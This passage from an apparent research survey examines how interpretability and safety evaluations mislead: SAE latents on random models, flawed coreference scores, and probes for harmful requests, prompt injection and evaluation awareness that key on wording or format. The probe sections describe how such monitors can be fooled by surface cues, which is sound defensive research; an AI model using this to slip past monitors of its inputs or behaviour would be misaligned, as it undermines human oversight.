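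Even an untrained model can produce latents like this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents, including ones for "span" and "file". The remaining latents were active on mixtures of text that they could not sensibly describe. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone does.

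Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on a much larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights they redrew at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
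- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

The test used 100 latents sampled from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent based on the text that activated it most. The same model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

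For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, and the control was near chance. Heap and colleagues write, however, that randomised models scored relatively low at smaller sizes, such as 70 million parameters, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. In their appendix captions they describe the 70-million-parameter versions as similar, so the gap there may be modest. They also report that scores distinguished trained from randomised versions of the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, which fits the pattern of larger gaps in smaller models. The paper's title is therefore broader than its finding, because whether the score can distinguish a trained model from a random one depends on the model, and the score seems to become less able to do so as size increases.

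What did differ was how many tokens each latent responded to. Heap and colleagues took the text that activated a latent most and calculated $p_t$, the share of the latent's total activation that fell on token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is 0 if a single token accounts for everything and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models it rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't show this rise. Individual latents followed the same pattern. In the randomised models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description did. Only the trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

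A latent's description can be misleading. One latent from a fully randomised model apparently responds to the token "Stark", since its three strongest examples contain "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its description is "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A researcher who saw only that description might think the latent is about power.

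It isn't clear why random weights preserve so much. A token always enters the model as the same list of numbers. Heap and colleagues show that multiplying a sparse mixture by a random matrix gives another sparse mixture, which an SAE can still separate into its components. In their toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make data sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

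Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the result but disputed its meaning. In a forum discussion of the paper's first version, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that all three sampled latents from random models were single-token latents, the easiest kind to describe. Another expected latents from random models to be much worse on inspection, and blamed the evaluation method. The current version of the paper agrees with most of this, and states that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones but that the average score does not show this.

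### A test with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with one latent per feature and a target for the number of active latents that matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

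In the more realistic version, some features were common and others very rare. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider decent reconstruction. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, recovered 43 percent.

The recovered features were almost all common ones, partly because missing a rare feature barely lowers the score. The most common features were active on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. Since their strengths came from the same distribution, missing one of the most common features lowers explained variance roughly 20,000 times as much as missing one of the rarest. If deception is rare in an SAE's training text, the SAE could lack a feature for it and still reconstruct activations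 well.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, one of the SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. So an SAE can reconstruct well whether it recovers almost none of the features or almost all of them. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones.

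### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They built three null baselines, meaning systems that lack the learning in question but go through the same scoring as the real one:

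- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Frozen encoder: random vectors determine which inputs excite a latent, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The headline comparisons are close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing (predicting a concept from the single best latent), 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance. However, no single baseline achieved all of these. The results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of the model Gemma 2 2B show the differences:

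| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The good probing result comes from the frozen decoder, and the good editing result comes from the soft-frozen one. "Match" also overstates how close some of the scores are. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs per SAE to detect a difference. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) likewise found that trained SAEs on a vision model reconstructed better than ones with random decoders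 in every setting, with fewer active features.

The editing score also gives credit to an edit that changes nothing. The test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The score averages the two parts, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails the first part completely and passes the second. One frozen decoder in the study, on Llama 3 8B, explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy exactly at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing is the counterpart of the all-singletons baseline, so a small difference between scores near 0.5 is little evidence about either dictionary. The comparison on layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE reached 0.720, is more informative.

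### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen direction can match a real feature only by luck. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$.

That is correct, but a direction can be useful without coming so close to a feature. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the random start and $\mathbf{v}$ a feature at right angles to it, as nearly all directions are in so large a space. The constraint permits

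$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v},$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have about 0.02. Every latent in the soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a good deal about some feature.

The paper's test of stricter limits suggests that this freedom matters for editing. With a minimum similarity of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score was 0.728, 0.712 and 0.681. When the directions started from the same kind of random start but couldn't move at all, it was 0.562, not far above the score for doing nothing. Probing showed no such drop (0.659, 0.639, 0.637, and 0.669 with no movement), which is good evidence that learned directions are unnecessary for a high score. Korznikov and colleagues plausibly suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. The editing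 result looks more like evidence that a little learning can raise the score a lot.

The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen baseline trains its encoder freely. Latents evidently don't need learned decoder directions to be describable, but most were hard to describe when the encoder was random. Only about 30 percent of those latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

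Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because they had seen decoder directions stay near their random starts after 5 and 10 percent of training, when reconstruction had almost stopped improving. The directions may move further with longer training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that the similarity between learned dictionaries keeps growing long after reconstruction has levelled off. On one layer of Pythia 410M, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the level for random dictionaries.

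Even when a baseline is clearly random, the result can depend on how the comparison is made. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the least frequently active latents of a dictionary with similar latents from a random one, by switching each off and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The dictionary's latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. After Noël divided each effect by the size of the change made to the activations, the ratio was about 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant.

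### How close the parallel is

A singleton and a single-token latent both earn credit without the kind of grouping that researchers care about. A singleton cluster contains only one mention, though, while a latent for "Stark" groups every occurrence of the token. That is a real regularity, and the latent's description can be true, but it is poor evidence for an abstract concept. In an invented example, a latent is active only on the word "lie". The description "text about lying" would predict its activity fairly well, but the latent would probably be inactive when a chatbot lies to a user, because the chatbot has little reason to use the word.

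In this respect the latent resembles another coreference baseline, which groups mentions whenever their main words match. Cattan and colleagues noted in 2020 that recent systems for linking mentions across documents beat such baselines by fairly small margins. A comparable test of a concept claim would require the unit to beat a baseline that uses only the identity of the current token.

The remedy doesn't carry over directly either. Coreference researchers can leave out singletons because the key identifies them, but token entropy is a matter of degree. High entropy alone also doesn't prove that a latent represents a concept, since the latents in Heap and colleagues' noise control had high entropy and were nearly impossible to describe. The closest equivalent would be to average the interpretability score only over latents that respond to many different tokens. In the randomised models,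 those were the latents whose descriptions tended to fail.

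## Does the score reward finding relevant text instead of sorting it correctly?

A system earns credit for a singleton, a mention it didn't link to any other. Several coreference scores also give it credit for a mention it put in entirely the wrong group, which Moosavi and Strube call the mention identification effect.

### Credit for wrong groups

Four mentions from the news item about Victoria Chen form two pairs in the key, {Victoria Chen, she} and {Megabucks Banking, the company}. A system that returns {Victoria Chen, the company} and {Megabucks Banking, she} has found all four mentions but paired none of them correctly, so MUC and LEA both give it 0. B-cubed gives it 0.5 because it counts each mention as correctly clustered with itself, which makes half of each two-member cluster correct. Entity-based CEAF also gives 0.5, since each wrong pair shares one member with a key pair. BLANC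 gives 0.25 because the response has no correct links but separates two of the four pairs of mentions that the key separates.

To see how much this matters in practice, Moosavi and Strube made a real system's output better and worse on purpose. They used what was then a leading system, on the 222 English test documents of the 2012 competition. For the better version, they looked for mentions that appeared in the key and that the system had linked to something, but never correctly. They found 1,075 and deleted them. This removes only wrong links, so precision should rise and recall should stay the same. For the worse version, they took mentions that the system had missed and joined them in 1,350 pairs, each made of two mentions that refer to different things. This should lower precision and again leave recall alone. The F1 scores were:

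| Output | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, entity | BLANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.60 | 60.52 | 57.05 | 61.31 |
| 1,075 wrong mentions deleted | 75.24 | 60.67 | 53.27 | 59.25 |
| 1,350 wrong pairs added | 69.38 | 62.21 | 58.35 | 67.68 |

Only MUC clearly rises when the output improves and falls when it gets worse. Entity-based CEAF and BLANC move in the wrong direction both times.

The scoring problem is mostly in recall. Under BLANC, adding the wrong pairs raises recall from 57.46 to 68.68, because each newly found mention forms correct non-links with mentions of other things. Under entity-based CEAF, recall rises from 54.88 to 64.82. Given the 4,532 key clusters, this gain means each wrong pair receives about a third as much credit as a perfect cluster.

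A developer could raise a system's BLANC score by adding wrong pairs. Although finding mentions is a real skill and one could defend a score that includes it, that flaw is another reason to report it separately from grouping, as Cattan and colleagues do. Their system found event mentions with an F1 of 80.1, but its CoNLL average for grouping them was only 54.4.

### Look-alike events

A test set can also hide poor sorting if it contains nothing that is easy to confuse. Each topic in ECB+, the news collection from the singleton experiment, has two subtopics. The reports in one subtopic all cover the same event, and those in the other cover a similar one, as with the two nominations for surgeon general. The second subtopic was added so that systems would encounter the same word used for different events.

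According to Cattan and colleagues, two leading systems avoided this difficulty by first grouping the reports by content and then looking for coreference only within each group. The grouping was nearly perfect because every topic has exactly two subtopics and few links run between them. Grouping would work less well on ordinary news, where an event from Barack Obama's presidency might come up in a political report, a book review or a sports story.

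Cattan and colleagues measured how much their own system's scores fell when it had to work on whole topics, leaving singletons out. Its CoNLL average fell from 71.1 to 62.0 with the correct mentions supplied, and from 54.4 to 48.6 when it had to find the mentions itself. With the correct mentions, B-cubed precision dropped by 16 points and recall by only 7, as one would expect from a system that merges look-alike events. With singletons counted, the average fell only from 81.0 to 76.0, which would have hidden nearly half of the loss. They didn't score the two earlier systems on whole topics, so we don't know how much the easier setting raised those systems' scores.

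### What probes for harmful requests had learned

The equivalent error in interpretability is to credit a unit with representing a concept when it responds only to a subject or a style of wording. Suppose a researcher tests a unit for "requests to help poison someone" on 50 such requests and 50 recipes. If the unit is active on any mention of poison, its precision and recall are both 1. If the researcher adds 50 questions from parents asking which cleaning products are poisonous, its recall is still 1 but its precision drops to 1/2.

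This is closer to the problem with ECB+ than to the problem with wrong pairs. Coreference researchers can remove the mention identification effect by choosing a different formula, but no formula can help the researcher with the recipes, because a unit for poison and a unit for poisoning give identical results on that test. The researcher can tell them apart only by using different negative examples (inputs without the concept).

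Something similar happened with probes that detect malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the activations of seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to separate one collection of malicious prompts from one collection of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using the model's activations, was usually more than 95 percent accurate.

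On new collections, the probes still correctly classified 79 to 95 percent of ordinary prompts as harmless, but they flagged at most 43 percent of the malicious ones, and in some cases almost none. One plausible reason is that the malicious training prompts came from collections made up largely of questions, while the ordinary ones were mostly instructions. A probe could separate these by grammatical form alone, and it would then classify malicious instructions as harmless.

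Wang and colleagues next tested whether the probes were responding to wording or intent. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts, the false alarms mostly disappeared. On prompts derived from two of the malicious collections, the false alarm rate fell from 64–79 percent to 0–17 percent. The prompts were harmless before and after the rewording, so the probes must have been responding to their wording.

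Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest. These prompts include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

The design has some weaknesses. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some of the harmless prompts may have read like misspelled harmful ones. The probes also used only the last token of each prompt. However, probes on early and middle layers had similar trouble with new collections, and a small neural network did about as badly as the linear probes on the altered prompts.

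Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because three of them classified 96.5 to 100 percent of prompts correctly when asked directly. This shows that the models could do better than the probes on the new collections. But it doesn't test whether they distinguish intent from wording, because the direct questions didn't include the altered prompts.

The results also don't show that every probe for harm relies only on surface cues. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and tested each probe only on types of prompt it hadn't been trained on. The AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. So the activations provided information that this classifier couldn't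 get from the text.

The probes' advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection, where they scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Automated moderation produced these labels, and some may be wrong. Even so, the contrast suggests that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Testing them only on ordinary instructions would have given a false alarm rate of 3 percent or less.

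### Choosing the negative examples

Researchers can also put look-alikes into the training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* for probes that detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The usual negative examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the positive examples in when they occur and how much the agent has just read. Seven numbers about the position and length of the conversation were enough for an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, close to the 0.97 or more that probes usually reach.

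Kale and Vishwanath made two kinds of harder negative. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the formatting of an injection but contains a harmless notice. Across six models, the standard probe flagged a median of 80 percent of the clean twins and 98 percent of the look-alikes. A logistic regression trained on the same data flagged medians of 59 and 95 percent. When they added both kinds of negative to its training data, the logistic regression flagged 17 and 11 percent and still caught most successful attacks.

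The two kinds of negative example corrected different mistakes. Adding only clean twins reduced false alarms on clean twins from 57 to 22 percent, but the probe still flagged 89 percent of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96 to 12 percent, but the probe still flagged 37 percent of clean twins. These figures come from a separate comparison, so the starting points differ slightly. Researchers therefore have to guess which cues a probe might use, and any cue they miss stays in the data. The improved probe still flagged 33 percent of a third kind of harmless text, instructions meant for a human reader, which it hadn't seen in training.

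The usual test had given every version of the probe a nearly perfect score, so it couldn't have revealed the problem or the improvement. A classifier that read only the text, trained on the same improved data, separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe, so the better negatives didn't show that the probe needed the model's activations. The probe's advantage was that its threshold transferred better to new applications, although how well it detected attacks there varied by model.

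The same doubt applies to claims that a model recognises when it is being tested. Researchers have supported these claims with probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) partly controlled for format and genre, and found that the signal largely followed the format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids much of the problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task, style, length and topic, but one is framed as a test and the other as a real request. Since the test versions can mention a benchmark explicitly, a probe could still learn to detect the word "benchmark" rather than recognise a test.

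Control tasks, an older precaution, don't cover these cases. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes how Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a second probe on random labels and called the difference between the two scores selectivity. If a probe does almost as well on random labels, it is flexible enough to memorise the data, and its high score is weak evidence about the model. But a probe that detects the word "poison" would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it had learned the wrong thing.

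### Separation without a key

Some studies plot the activations for two kinds of input, see two clouds and measure how far apart they are, without testing a classifier. Two common measures, the silhouette coefficient and the Davies–Bouldin index, need no key because they use only each point's position and group. The groups can come from a clustering algorithm or a researcher's labels.

For a point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and $b_i$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

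$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the silhouette coefficient is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a value near 0 means that they overlap.

The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of the groups with the distance between their centres. If $S_i$ is the average distance of the points in group $i$ from the group's centre, and $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of groups $i$ and $j$, then for $n$ groups

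$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}.$$

Lower is better. With two groups, it is just the sum of the two spreads divided by the distance between the centres.

For example, if one group lies at 0 and 2 on a line and another at 10 and 12, the silhouette coefficient is about 0.80 and the Davies–Bouldin index is 0.2. These values are the same whether the groups are harmful and harmless prompts or questions and instructions. A high separation score is evidence that, for these inputs at this layer, the groups differ from each other more than the inputs within each group do. It can't show which difference between the inputs is responsible. When Wang and colleagues plotted activations, the malicious prompts and their harmless copies fell in the same region, although they differed in intent.

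*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a label can hide this. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of many people, and divided the false answers into two kinds. Some are little more than guesses about a person the model has almost no information about. Others come from a real but misleading association. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. To tell the two kinds apart, they stopped the model from using the person's name at later tokens and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted a false answer as association-driven if its predictions changed more than those for true answers did on average.

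| False answers compared with true ones | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | AUROC of a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, Llama | 0.397 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Guesses, Mistral | 0.327 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Association-driven, Llama | 0.002 | 14.22 | 0.69 |
| Association-driven, Mistral | −0.001 | 25.25 | 0.63 |

About 84 percent of Llama's false answers were guesses, so a researcher who put all the false answers together could find fair separation between true and false answers and call it a representation of truth. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person. In support of this, the number of views of a person's Wikipedia page separated Llama's guesses from its true answers with an AUROC of 0.87, but did no better than chance on the association-driven answers, at 0.48. Part of the contrast follows from the method, since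 Cheang and colleagues sorted the false answers by a measurement inside the model. Silhouettes between 0.25 and 0.5 are also weak by a common rule of thumb, though high values are hard to reach in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

For the same reason, a silhouette near 0 doesn't prove that the information is missing. For example, two round clouds of points in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3 8B's activations, might each have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, with their centres 6 apart. A probe along the line between the centres would classify 99.9 percent of the points correctly. But two points in the same cloud are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 90.5$ apart, and two points in different clouds $\sqrt{2 \times 4096 + 6^2} \approx 90.7$. The silhouette is therefore about 0.002 and the Davies–Bouldin index about 21, much like the values for the association-driven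 answers. Real activations don't form round clouds, but the example shows that the two indices can miss a difference confined to one direction. Probes trained to find a difference did poorly, which is better evidence that these false answers resemble true ones.

Separation also depends on which harmless inputs a study uses. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle layer to estimate how uncertain a model is about the next token at each point in a prompt. It scores a prompt by the share of steps at which this uncertainty moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, rather than by a silhouette. The score separated harmful prompts from two collections of mostly routine requests with a mean AUROC of 0.941 for Llama, 0.941 for Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. With harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste,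 the means fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436.

These values are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts tended to get higher harm scores than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, but overlap alone wouldn't explain this, since complete overlap would give 0.5. Something other than harm must be pushing the scores apart. It could be prompt length, which affects how uncertainty develops and which the study didn't test as a baseline. Some labels are also debatable, since the harmless set includes a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials.

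In one case, separation did go along with behaviour. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) counted a question as known if a model answered it correctly at least seven times out of ten, and as unknown if it failed at least seven times. They then trained a single layer to move the activations for known and unknown questions apart. As the silhouette between the two groups rose, the model made up fewer answers to unknown questions, and a curve fitted to the two measures had an $R^2$ of 0.945. The rise in the silhouette is unsurprising, given the training's aim. The change in behaviour is more informative, because the training never specified what the model should write. It is evidence that changing these activations affects whether the model answers. A silhouette measured on an unaltered model couldn't have provided that evidence.

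## Which scores miss a concept that is drawn too broadly or too narrowly?

Even with well-chosen negative examples, a test can mislead if its score responds to only one kind of error. Coreference scoring provides an extreme example. The English test set of the 2012 competition has 348 sections, with 19,764 mentions in 4,532 key clusters. When Moosavi and Strube joined all the mentions within each section, MUC gave the result an F1 of 87.91, compared with 72.60 for the leading system of the time. Recall was 100 percent because the response kept no mentions apart. Precision was still 78.44 percent because MUC counts the links needed to build the clusters. The response takes 19,764 − 348 = 19,416 links and the key takes 19,764 − 4,532 = 15,232, so about 78 percent of the response's links count as correct.

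The opposite response puts every mention in its own cluster, which gives a B-cubed precision of 100 percent on any data. On this test set its recall would be 4,532/19,764, or 23 percent, for an F1 of 0.37. The failure is visible in the low F1 here, but a researcher who reported only precision would see a perfect score.

Researchers can make the same two errors when they label a unit. If a unit is active on pets and they label it "animals", the label is too broad, and recall falls because the unit is active on only some animals. If they label it "dogs", the label is too narrow, and precision falls because the unit is also active on other pets.

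### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores detect these errors. They collected 18 scores for descriptions of units, most of them from 19 earlier studies. They swap the usual meanings of precision and recall, a choice they call arbitrary, so the first two rows of the table below restore the standard names.

For the pet neuron, precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) is highest for the right label. It divides the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron by the number that contain the concept, activate the neuron, or both. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

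Two tests extend this to real units. In the missing-labels test, each input that contains the concept has a 50 percent chance of losing its label, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, other inputs, chosen at random, gain the label until about twice as many inputs have it, which makes the concept too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a score only if it fell by that much for more than 90 percent of units. They used neurons and probes from vision and language models, and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell.

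| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| AUROC, label predicts unit | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| AUROC, unit predicts label | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
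| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |

No other score passed. The two AUROC rows matter because both kinds of AUROC are common in interpretability. Heap and colleagues used the kind that measures how well a description predicts when a latent is active, which often misses labels that are too broad. Studies of probes use the other kind, which often misses probes that respond to much more than the concept.

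The five passing scores all require both good precision and good recall. For yes-or-no data, cosine similarity equals $\sqrt{PR}$, the geometric mean of precision and recall, and correlation comes close to this when the concept is rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, IoU is F1 divided by 2 − F1, and AUPRC summarises precision across levels of recall. If a unit matches its concept perfectly, deleting half the labels halves its precision, and doubling them halves its recall. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 in both cases, however rare the concept is, so a study also has to report precision and recall to show which error occurred.

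Random deletions are cruder than the mistakes people make when they name things. But when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, the results were essentially the same. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, and a score that passes can still have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, changes if you add a constant to all of a unit's activations.

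### Why the strongest activations aren't enough

Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. This measures precision at a high threshold. For the pet neuron, the raters would see dogs and cats, and "animal" fits all of them. They would never see the bear that left the neuron inactive, and only examples like that could show that "animal" is too broad. The same test would give "text" a perfect score for any latent in a language model, because all the inputs are text.

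The practice persists mainly because it requires less labeling. People only have to label the inputs that activate the unit, whereas measuring recall requires labels for the other inputs too. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that had used one of the five passing scores. They also suggest that the practice contributed to an illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021, in which neurons in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another.

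Adding a few random inputs doesn't help much. Bills and colleagues, and later Bricken and colleagues, calculated correlations on a sample of half top-activating inputs and half random inputs. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, with 25 inputs of each kind, doubling the labels lowered the correlation for only 60 percent of real units. For simulated units, the correlation fell in 93 percent of runs when 1 input in 10 contained the concept, but in only 23 percent at 1 in 100 and 3 percent at 1 in 1,000.

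These numbers follow from how the inputs are sampled. The top inputs already have the label, so a false label can appear only among the 25 random ones. If 1 input in 1,000 has a false label, the chance of drawing at least one is $1 - 0.999^{25}$, or about 2.5 percent, so almost all samples contain no sign that the label is too broad.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes two scores for descriptions of a latent, each of which misses a different error. The generation score measures how often the latent is active on text that a language model writes to fit the description. An overly broad description scores badly because much of that text leaves the latent inactive, but one that is slightly too narrow scores well. For the discrimination score, a model judges whether the description matches each of a set of activating and random examples. An overly narrow description scores badly because it misses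 some activating examples, but one that is slightly too broad scores well. A researcher who uses only one of these scores will therefore tend to favour descriptions that err in one direction.

Recall can be low even when a latent seems easy to interpret. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this without a written description of the latent. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 snippets that activated it, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new snippets also activated it. Some latents with a clear theme activated on only a small or moderate share of the new snippets. The language model may have missed what the original snippets had in common, or the latent may be narrower than its theme, perhaps because other latents cover the rest.

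Researchers can also label all the active inputs and a random sample of the inactive ones, then weight each sampled inactive input by the number it stands for. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend a correction of this kind. It removes the bias, but recall is still hard to estimate for rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 100 deceptive outputs in a million and misses another 100, so its true recall is 50 percent. A researcher who labels 1,000 inactive outputs has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of finding any of the missed ones. If none turn up, the estimated recall is 100 percent. If one does, it counts as about 1,000 missed outputs, and the estimate drops to 9 percent.

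### Neurons with a known function

The label tests show whether a score changes when the label gets worse, but not whether the correct label scores highest. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the scores on units whose function they knew, mostly final-layer neurons in a classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

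Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Accuracy scored 0.72, precision alone 0.67, and correlation on the half-top, half-random sample 0.66. Correlation may have beaten F1 because it uses the full range of activations, while F1 requires a threshold, and no single threshold suits all neurons.

But the gap between passing and failing scores was not always large. Recall alone reached 0.80, almost as high as F1, possibly because most of the wrong descriptions name an unrelated class, which a score can reject without being able to tell "dogs" from "animals". Final-layer neurons may also differ from the hidden units that researchers usually want to describe. The main evidence against using precision or recall alone therefore comes from the label tests.

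### Clusters that match a label

Some researchers let an algorithm group a model's activations first and look for the concepts afterwards. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, took about 210,000 words in context from news articles and sorted their activations into 1,000 clusters per layer. They counted a cluster as matching a human category, such as a part of speech, if at least 90 percent of its words carried that label. This share is known as purity. For a cluster $c$ and the sets of words $L$ that carry each label,

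$$\text{purity}(c) = \max_{L} \frac{|c \cap L|}{|c|}.$$

Purity is the precision of the cluster for its best label. The formula doesn't include the size of $L$, so a cluster of ten nouns is perfectly pure even if the other ten thousand nouns are in other clusters. ConceptX, a related method by Sajjad and colleagues, uses the same 90 percent rule. The formula in their paper divides by the size of the human category, which would make it recall, but their explanation and examples describe the share of the cluster that belongs to the category.

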